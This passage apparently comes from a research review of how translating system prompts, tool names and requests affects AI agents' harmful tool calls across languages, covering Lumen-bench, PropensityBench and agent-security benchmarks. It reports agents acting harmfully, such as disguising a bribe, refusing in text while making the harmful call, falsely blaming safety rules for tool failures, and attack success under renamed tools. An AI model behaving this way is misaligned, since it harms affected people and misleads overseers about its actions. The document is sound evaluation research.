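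Such instructions can have large effects. In Bonás, Laitz and colleagues' *Lumen-bench* (2026), replacing an ethical system prompt with a neutral one raised the rate of harmful actions from 2.76 to 13.64 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful single-message requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53 percent on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Neither result shows the effect of translating an instruction, but both suggest that a model's safety can depend heavily on its system prompt.

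Some evidence suggests that the language of an instruction also affects whether a model follows it. An English system prompt with a Hindi request matches the mixed-language pair that most favoured the higher-priority instruction in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*. Translating the safety instruction may therefore remove an advantage it has in English.

The wording of the tool description could also affect the call rate. In a separate experiment in English, Nawal and colleagues gave the four small models a stronger safety warning in the system prompt, a sentence in the tool description forbidding harmful use, or both. The average call rate fell from 67.7 percent to 62.1 percent with the system prompt warning, 59.8 percent with the added sentence in the tool description, and 55.8 percent with both. However, one model, Qwen2.5 3B, called the tool more often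 with the stronger system prompt warning (82.4 percent, up from 67.2).

Separating the two effects would require running the same requests four times, once for each combination of English or Hindi system prompt and English or Hindi tool descriptions. Repeating these runs without the safety sentence would show how much of the rise depends on that sentence. The reverse mixture suggested for MAPS, with English requests and a Hindi interface, would also help.

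### Which requests the test used

The rates with an English interface should match those in the main experiment, since the models, languages and interface are the same. They nearly match in Chinese but are far lower in the other three languages.

| Request language | Closed models, main experiment | Closed models, localization test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44.0 | 41.7 | −2.3 |
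| Hindi | 43.4 | 26.7 | −16.7 |
| Igbo | 73.3 | 52.7 | −20.6 |
| Swahili | 55.0 | 41.7 | −13.3 |

The localization test evidently used only some of the requests, but Nawal and colleagues don't say which. The published percentages are consistent with 240 pairs of runs in each language (239 in Igbo). With four models, that would be 60 of the 296 requests.

A random sample of 60 wouldn't easily produce this pattern. The closed models had almost the same call rate in Chinese and Hindi in the main experiment, but here the rates are 15 points apart. Copyright may be involved, since the Hindi rate is about what one would expect from a sample with no copyright requests, while the Chinese rate fits a sample with the usual share. Perhaps the sample or some setting differed between languages.

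The comparison within each row of the localization results is still fair, because both rates come from the same requests and models. But the differences can't be assumed to be the same size on the full set, so adding 12 points to the main Igbo rate of 73.3 percent would not reliably estimate the rate with a localized interface. If the researchers picked requests that models had declined in earlier runs, the rate would also tend to rise a little on any rerun, translated or not. This effect should be small at temperature 0, and nothing in the study suggests that they chose requests this way. A list of the requests would show whether they did.

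The researchers also don't report benign calls with the localized interface, so it isn't known whether the models became less cautious or just more inclined to use a tool described in the user's language. They report no harm rate after the call, so it's unclear whether the extra pages led to more harmful answers. They also pool the four models, so GPT-4.1 could have produced nearly all of the increase, as it did among the closed models in Chinese and Hindi in the main experiment.

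The intervals in the table reflect variation between requests. They also leave out uncertainty from translation, because each language has only one translation of the system prompt. If a translator rendered "safe" with a word closer to "secure", that choice would affect all 240 pairs in that language. The researchers checked the translations for errors of meaning and found no serious ones. The same mistake is unlikely to occur in four languages, so translation errors might change the size of an increase but probably didn't cause all of the increases.

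Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that English interfaces aren't the main reason models fetch pages for more harmful requests in other languages. They are much weaker evidence about tool descriptions, which may account for all of the increase or none of it.

### Translating the request into English first

Translating each request into English before the agent sees it can also remove the mix of languages. The closed models' call rate in the original English was 39.1 percent.

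| Original language | Request in that language | Translated into English first | Remaining gap with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44.0 | 45.6 | 6.5 |
| Hindi | 43.4 | 42.1 | 3.0 |
| Igbo | 73.3 | 50.0 | 10.9 |
| Swahili | 55.0 | 42.7 | 3.6 |

This removed about two thirds of the gap in Igbo and more than three quarters of it in Swahili. The gap in Hindi was already small, and the gap in Chinese grew slightly. In all four languages, calls remained more common than in the original English, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

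The Igbo results from the two experiments combined are clearer evidence than either experiment alone that mixing languages is not the main problem. The call rate was 50.0 percent with everything in English and 73.3 percent with only the request in Igbo. With nearly everything in Igbo, it rose by a further 12 points on the smaller set of requests. Calls increased with the amount of Igbo. If mixing were the main problem, the call rate should have been highest when only the request was in Igbo.

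As with MAPS, the remaining gap probably comes from wording changes caused by translating twice. According to the strictest judge, only 74 percent of the Igbo requests fully kept both their meaning and their harmful intent. If a request loses its most alarming word when it is translated into Igbo, translating it back won't restore that word.

### Translating the page and choosing the answer's language

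The researchers also translated the tool's result while leaving the request in English. On its own, this had no consistent effect on harm after the call. The average harm rate fell by 0.9 points for the small models and 3.1 for the closed ones, but it rose for some languages and fell for others. The two larger open models had different length limits in the two conditions, so their results aren't comparable. After reading a translated page, the closed models declined to help in 9 percent of cases and gave the language as the reason.

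One reason for the small effect may be that the closed models still wrote about 96 percent of their answers in English. So Nawal and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the models to answer in English in one run and in the page's language in another. Among requests for which a closed model called the tool in both runs, the harm rate was 50.3 percent with answers in English and 57.4 percent with answers in the page's language. With GPT-5.5 as a second judge, the rate rose similarly, from 48.7 to 54.1 percent.

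Nearly all of the increase was in Chinese and Hindi, where harm rose by 12.3 points and refusals fell by 8 to 10 points. In Igbo and Swahili, refusals became more common, and harm changed by only 1.4 points on average. That average combines a drop of 21.7 points for GPT-4.1 in Swahili with increases for the other three models.

The language instruction also seems to have affected whether the models fetched the page, since they read the instruction before deciding. The closed models gave 1,914 answers that the judge could score when they had to write in English, and 1,602 when they had to write in the page's language. Multiplying by the harm rates for all scored answers (43.5 and 57.4 percent) gives about 830 harmful answers in English and 920 in the page's language, a rise of about a tenth, which is much smaller than the rise in the harm rate.

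A tester who localizes a system prompt may well add a line such as "always answer in Hindi", because the real product would have one. These results suggest that the line can change the score even if everything else stays in English.

### How capability failures pass for refusals

The small models' harm rate fell from 64.3 percent in English to 52.7 percent in the lower-resource languages. If answers were sorted only into harmful and non-harmful, these models would appear safer in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini sort a sample of the non-harmful answers by why they were harmless. The table applies its labels to all scored answers after a call, in percent.

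| Models | Request language | Harmful | Refused | Failed | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | English | 64.3 | 25.7 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Small open | Chinese and Hindi | 58.4 | 26.4 | 14.7 | 0.5 |
| Small open | Lower-resource | 52.7 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| Closed | English | 46.5 | 47.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Closed | Chinese and Hindi | 67.2 | 28.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Closed | Lower-resource | 60.7 | 32.4 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

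The small models refused about a quarter of the time in every language. Their harm rate fell because they failed more often, by misunderstanding the task, writing something too general to be useful, or producing garbled text. The closed models rarely failed, and they became more harmful outside English because they refused less.

The difference is sharper when the agent also has to write in the other language. When the request was in English but the page was translated and the agent was told to answer in Igbo or Swahili, 18 percent of the small models' non-harmful answers were refusals, and 79 percent were failures or statements that the model couldn't handle the language. That second share was 40 percent in Chinese and 51.5 percent in Hindi. Some of the vague answers may have been deliberate, and if none of them count as failures, the Hindi share drops to 34.5 percent. For the closed and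 larger open models, refusals made up at least 70 percent of non-harmful answers in every language.

The researchers also compared these results with the comprehension test. Leaving out the copyright requests, the small models' harm rate on requests they had understood was 68 percent in English and 71 percent in the lower-resource languages. On requests they hadn't understood, the rate fell from 64 percent in English to 54 percent in the lower-resource languages, which accounts for the entire apparent gain in safety. More than half of the answers to misunderstood requests were still harmful. The agent had just read a page chosen because it directly helps with the harmful act, so summarising the page could be enough to produce a harmful answer.

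A reply without a tool call is just as ambiguous. In Lao and Haitian Creole, all 426 of the closed models' replies without a call were refusals, excluding 100 empty replies from Claude Sonnet 4. Only 54 to 66 percent of the small models' replies without a call were refusals. Gemma 4 31B sometimes gave a harmful answer from memory instead of calling the tool, including in a quarter of its Igbo replies without a call. A scorer that counts every missing call as a refusal would mark those answers safe.

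The same problem occurs in chatbot tests. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a model that gave confused answers to about 30 percent of harmful mixed-language prompts, though a test with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would have rated it 96 percent safe. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, dropped copyright requests from a multilingual test of Llama 3.1 8B because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge model for conversational replies because the form of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the model is refusing or is unable to do the task.

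No human checked the audit's labels. Native speakers agreed with GPT-4o's harm scores on 85 percent of English answers, 81 percent of Chinese ones and 78 percent of Hindi ones, but nobody checked the scores in the other four languages. When the researchers translated a sample of answers to Igbo requests into English and scored them again, the verdict changed for 28 percent, more often from safe to harmful than the reverse. The call rates are the study's most reliable numbers because they don't depend on a judge.

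These results come from a single run of each case. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) repeated each prompt ten times and found less consistent behaviour in low-resource languages. With 296 requests and several models, relying on single runs shouldn't change the averages much, but it makes any one model's rate in Igbo less certain.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

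The localization test used four models from 2025, all well behind current models. No one seems to have repeated it on newer ones.

The study includes one closed model that refuses much more often, the reasoning model o4-mini, but its results appear only in a supplementary table and cover only an English interface. It called the tool for 1.7 percent of harmful requests in English, 6.4 percent in Hindi, 16.9 percent in Igbo and 18.9 percent in Lao. A model that is far more cautious overall can therefore still have a large relative gap between languages.

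Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 don't show whether such a gap remains, because they combine seven languages in one figure, and Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole aren't among them. The requests are also single messages rather than tasks with tools.

The closest independent evidence comes from Bonás and colleagues, who tested 30 models released between 2024 and 2026, including GPT-5.4, with system prompts in the user's language. With the ethical prompt, the models took harmful actions more often in Hindi and Portuguese than in English. This fits the idea that a fully Hindi prompt doesn't restore English levels of caution. But they didn't test Hindi requests with an English system prompt, so their results can't show whether translating the system prompt made the models less safe.

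## Lumen-bench: neutral tool names and refusals that accompany harmful calls

The agent in the web-retrieval experiments had one plainly named tool, `fetch_url`. Lumen-bench, a benchmark from October 2026, gives agents 21 office tools with similarly plain names and tasks such as hiding job applications from women. Bonás and colleagues chose plain names because a name like `commit_fraud` might prompt a refusal by itself. This is a problem for translators because a translated name can sound more or less criminal than the original.

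### How the benchmark works

The researchers wrote 108 Portuguese requests that are clearly wrong but sound like ordinary office work, such as deleting a project's emails before a court asks for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Each request has a plain version and five versions with an added sentence of social pressure, such as a claim that the legal department has approved it.

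Every version runs under two system prompts, both in the language of the request. The neutral prompt describes the agent's role and tools. The ethical prompt adds an instruction to politely refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests and explain why. That makes 6,480 cases for each of 30 models, or 194,400 trials.

The tools return simulated results, so an agent probably won't get stuck because it wrote a name in the wrong script. A judge model, o4-mini, then reads the request, the agent's text and its calls. If the calls carry out the harmful request, the case counts as a harmful action regardless of the agent's text.

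In all five prompt languages, the calls that Bonás and colleagues print have English function names and argument fields. After a Hindi request to show only male candidates, for example, Llama 3.3 70B called `configure_system` with the value "male" and told the user in Hindi that it had done so. The researchers don't specify the language of the tool descriptions, but they sent the same 21 tools with every prompt, which suggests a single set of descriptions, probably in English. Anyone citing Lumen-bench as evidence about localized descriptions would first need to check the tool definitions released with it.

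### How much a telling name matters

A tool named `process_candidate` can filter job applicants by qualifications or by gender, so the model has to judge the request and the arguments. If the tool were called `discriminate_candidates`, the model could refuse because of the name alone. Bonás and colleagues argue that tools in real software rarely have names that signal harm. They didn't test a version with such names, but two other projects have measured the difference they make in English.

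*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a task and two tools for completing it. The safe tool always returned an error. The other worked, but the system prompt named it, forbade its use and described the harm it would cause. Up to 12 messages then put the agent under growing pressure to finish. The researchers ran each scenario with a harmful-sounding name for the forbidden tool, such as `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access`, and again with a benign one, such as `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The table shows how often the agent used the forbidden tool, in percent.

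| Model | Harmful-sounding name | Benign name |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of 12 models | 46.9 | 64.2 |

The tool's name had the most effect on the models that looked safest, though models already near 80 percent had little room to get worse. The name also changed the ranking: of the 12 models, o4-mini was the third safest when tools had harmful-sounding names and the fifth safest when they had benign ones. No user asks for anything harmful in these scenarios, so they measure whether an agent takes a forbidden shortcut, not whether it refuses a harmful request.

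The second project changed tool names in existing attack benchmarks. In the Agent Security Bench, which supplied the attacks for MAPS, many of the attacker's tools have names like `DNSPoisoning`. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, replaced them with names like `DNSConfiguration`. The attack success rate then rose by 11.7 percentage points on GPT-5 mini and 13.2 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The milder name also appeared in the injected instruction, so the agent's input contained it twice.

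In another benchmark, MCPTox, most tools already had neutral names. Giving them threatening names lowered attack success by 11 points on GPT-5 mini and 4.1 on Claude Haiku 4.5. But on GPT-5 mini, a different neutral name of the same length and style lowered it by 8.5 points, so most of the 11-point drop didn't require a threatening word. Changing a name can affect attack success, as it can accuracy, even if the new name is neutral.

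The effect was much weaker in AgentDojo, where attackers misuse ordinary tools. Threatening names and descriptions barely changed attack success on GPT-4o mini, but they lowered the model's completion rate by 5.4 points on legitimate tasks that needed the renamed tool.

### What translation does to the warning

Suppose a tester needs a Hindi name for a tool called `commit_fraud`. `dhokhadhadi_karen` uses the ordinary Hindi word for fraud, while `herapheri_karen` uses a looser word that covers anything from embezzlement to petty trickery. A translator could defend either, but the looser word might make a model more willing to call the tool. The tester would then measure a drop in caution caused by the translator's word choice.

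The 11.7-point change on GPT-5 mini, entirely within English, is close to the 14.6-point average gap that MAPS found between English and other languages with the same model, though the two studies count successes somewhat differently. Renaming can't explain the MAPS gap, because MAPS kept its tool names in English. But if MAPS had translated them into milder names, that alone could have produced a gap of similar size.

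Leaving `commit_fraud` in English keeps the warning in the tool's name identical across languages, which makes scores easier to compare. But a model that reacts to the English word may seem as cautious in Hindi as in English even if it understood little of the Hindi request. No one seems to have tested whether a Hindi name would be as effective a warning.

With neutral names, the translator has less to get wrong, though some neutral names still carry associations. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) looks at agents that blame a safety rule when a tool has failed. When the system prompt contained safety language, 9 of the 15 false explanations it records involved a tool called `fetch_medical_record`. Fifteen cases are too few to conclude much about the name, but Lumen-bench has a similar tool, `access_medical_record`. Such false explanations also make it harder to tell refusals from capability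 failures using an agent's final message. An agent that couldn't find a patient because the name was in the wrong script might tell the user that privacy rules prevent it from helping.

### Harmful actions in five languages

Bonás and colleagues compared each model's results on the same requests in English and in another language, then corrected the p-values for the four comparisons under each prompt. The first column of figures below gives the average rate of harmful actions under the ethical prompt, calculated from the rates they publish for groups of models. The other columns show how many of the 30 models acted harmfully more often or less often than in English, and the rest were tied.

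| Language | Average rate, ethical prompt | More / less often, ethical prompt | Corrected p | More / less often, neutral prompt | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Hindi | 5.4% | 14 / 4 | 0.006 | 18 / 8 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese | 2.0% | 14 / 5 | 0.007 | 13 / 11 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 2.0% | 10 / 8 | 0.37 | 22 / 4 | 0.003 |
| Chinese | 3.0% | 7 / 9 | 0.46 | 19 / 7 | 0.16 |

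The increases in Hindi and Portuguese are statistically significant under the ethical prompt, as are those in Hindi and Spanish under the neutral prompt. The Hindi result under the neutral prompt is fragile, because its corrected p-value rises to 0.08 if the analysis includes only the 102 requests that stayed the same throughout data collection.

The average in Chinese is higher than in Portuguese, but only the Portuguese result is significant, because a few models account for the Chinese average, while many models got slightly worse in Portuguese. Without two Llama models that had missing results, the rate in Chinese was slightly lower than in English, and the average gap between Hindi and English fell from about 4 points to 2.

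One of those two, Llama 3.1 8B, is the most extreme, acting harmfully under the ethical prompt in 1.23 percent of English cases and 40.22 percent of Hindi ones. In one example, it refused in English to hide female candidates, but in Hindi it called `process_candidate` with a filter for men. This small model from 2024 accounts for about a third of the average gap between Hindi and English.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool calls in response to the harmful requests, in any language or under either prompt. They may still be less careful in Hindi, but Lumen-bench's requests are too blatant to show it. A test of current models would need harder cases.

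Portuguese was the original language, so bad translation into Portuguese can't have caused the Portuguese result. This is an advantage over most of the comparisons in other benchmarks. But the translation into English might have caused it, because if Claude turned a casual Portuguese request into blunter English, models would have had more reason to refuse the English version. No bilingual reviewer systematically checked the translations, and at least some contained obvious mistakes. Ten of the stored responses that the researchers used to compare judges answered requests that were labeled Hindi or Chinese but were still in English.

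### The ethical prompt worked less well in Hindi

The rise in harmful actions without the ethical prompt, from 2.76 to 13.64 percent, is an average over all five languages. A safety instruction may work less well in some languages than in others, as the web-retrieval results suggested.

Bonás and colleagues don't discuss this, but readers can estimate the number of substantive calls under each prompt from percentages in the paper's appendix. A substantive call does more than read data and has at least one real argument. Every language has 19,440 trials under each prompt.

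| Language | Substantive calls, ethical prompt | Substantive calls, neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 290 | about 2,300 | 8 |
| Spanish | about 390 | about 2,800 | 7 |
| Portuguese | about 620 | about 2,600 | 4 |
| Chinese | about 670 | about 2,700 | 4 |
| Hindi | about 1,080 | about 3,400 | 3 |

The ethical prompt reduced calls by a factor of about eight in English but only three in Hindi. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B would raise the Hindi ratio to about four at most, so that model explains at most part of the gap. The Portuguese ratio understates the prompt's effect on harm, because more than a third of the Portuguese calls under the ethical prompt weren't harmful.

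This supports the suspicion that a safety instruction is somewhat less effective in Hindi. But the Hindi requests were never paired with an English prompt, so the requests themselves could also be the cause.

The effect of a safety instruction also depends on the model. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models on requests for data the models were not supposed to access. Adding a safety instruction raised the share of runs with no forbidden call from 31 to 73 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 80 to 95 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If translation halved the instruction's effect, GPT-5.2's score would therefore fall much more than Claude's.

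### Refusing in text and acting anyway

The judge found a refusal or objection alongside a harmful call in 8.57 percent of cases with a substantive call (1,441 of 16,822). Bonás and colleagues call this the say-do gap. In one case without an outright refusal, Qwen3 14B sent a 50,000-real bribe to an environmental inspector, disguised the payment in the records, and then warned the user that bribery is prohibited.

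The existence of such cases is more certain than their frequency. In a sample of 607 responses, o4-mini labelled 8.7 percent as say-do cases, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 8.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 6.9 percent. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese responses without knowing which models had written them. The researcher agreed with 14 of o4-mini's 21 say-do labels and found two more say-do cases among 24 responses that o4-mini had labelled as simple compliance.

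Extrapolating the human labels to all the substantive calls gives an estimated share of 12.9 percent (95 percent interval, 4.9 to 24.1). More than half of this comes from the two extra cases, because simple compliance is by far the most common label. The interval also assumes that the judge makes the same errors in every language. No one checked this, and there are no human labels for Hindi, Chinese, Spanish or English.

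Other studies have found the same behaviour. When a system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, Cartagena and Teixeira found forbidden calls in 211 of the 266 runs (79 percent) that ended in a refusal. Some agents may have decided to refuse only after making the call, but a real tool would already have returned the data by then.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared separate runs of similar requests with and without tools. When given tools, each of five open models made an unsafe call on between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests it refused in chat. The requests in the runs with tools also named the tools to use, which may have encouraged the calls. Even so, a translated chatbot test is a poor substitute for a translated agent test.

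### Why a translated test needs to score both

A scorer that reads only the text would miss harm in every language, but more in some than in others. Under the ethical prompt, refusals or objections accompanied 40 percent of substantive calls in Chinese, 22 percent in Hindi and 8 percent in English. Llama 3.1 8B produced 218 of the 268 Chinese cases, so the high Chinese rate reflects that model more than the language.

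A scorer that accepted every refusal or objection at face value could still distort the comparison between Chinese and English. The average rate of harmful actions under the ethical prompt was about 3.0 percent in Chinese and 1.4 percent in English. With such a scorer, the rates would be about 1.6 and 1.3 percent, and most of the gap would disappear.

Counting calls without reading them causes the opposite error. When asked to delete logs to cover up a data breach, MiniMax M2.7 refused and used `submit_report` to tell the compliance department. Qwen3.5 35B made substantive calls in about 5 percent of cases but acted harmfully in fewer than 1 percent. Treating every such call as harmful would overstate its rate of harmful actions almost sixfold.

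The scorer also has to recognise a defensive call in the user's language. Bonás and colleagues replayed the stored calls in a simulated company, where a rule identifies reports to the authorities by words such as "compliance", "legal" or the Portuguese "ouvidoria" (ombudsman) in the recipient's name. The rule would miss a report sent to a department with a Hindi name, so a tester who relied on it would undercount defensive calls in Hindi. The main results aren't affected, because they come from the judge.

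The replay showed that refusing in text doesn't usually cancel the action. In say-do cases, where the agent refused in text but made the harmful calls anyway, the calls changed something in the simulated company 69 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when the agent simply complied.

### Benign controls

The benchmark pairs 11 of its harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same kinds of operation, such as paying an authorised invoice instead of a bribe. Models completed 82.8 percent of the 3,300 harmless trials. They took harmful actions in 9.9 percent of the pairs where they had completed the harmless task, about the same as the 9.5 percent across all pairs.

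The controls are more informative for individual models. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its benign trials, so inability to use the tools evidently doesn't explain why it did nothing harmful in the matching trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did nothing harmful, but it completed only 61 benign trials, so it may have been unable to complete some of the harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completed just 22, and its harmful rate might be even higher if it were better at using tools.

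These controls are less useful for comparing languages. The main table lists completed benign tasks by model, so it doesn't show whether models had more trouble with the tools in Hindi than in English. The scoring may also be stricter for benign tasks, which count as complete only if the arguments pass fixed checks, while the judge can recognise a harmful call even if an argument is imperfect. An agent that writes an argument in the wrong language could therefore fail a benign task, yet the same kind of call in a harmful task could still be labelled harmful.
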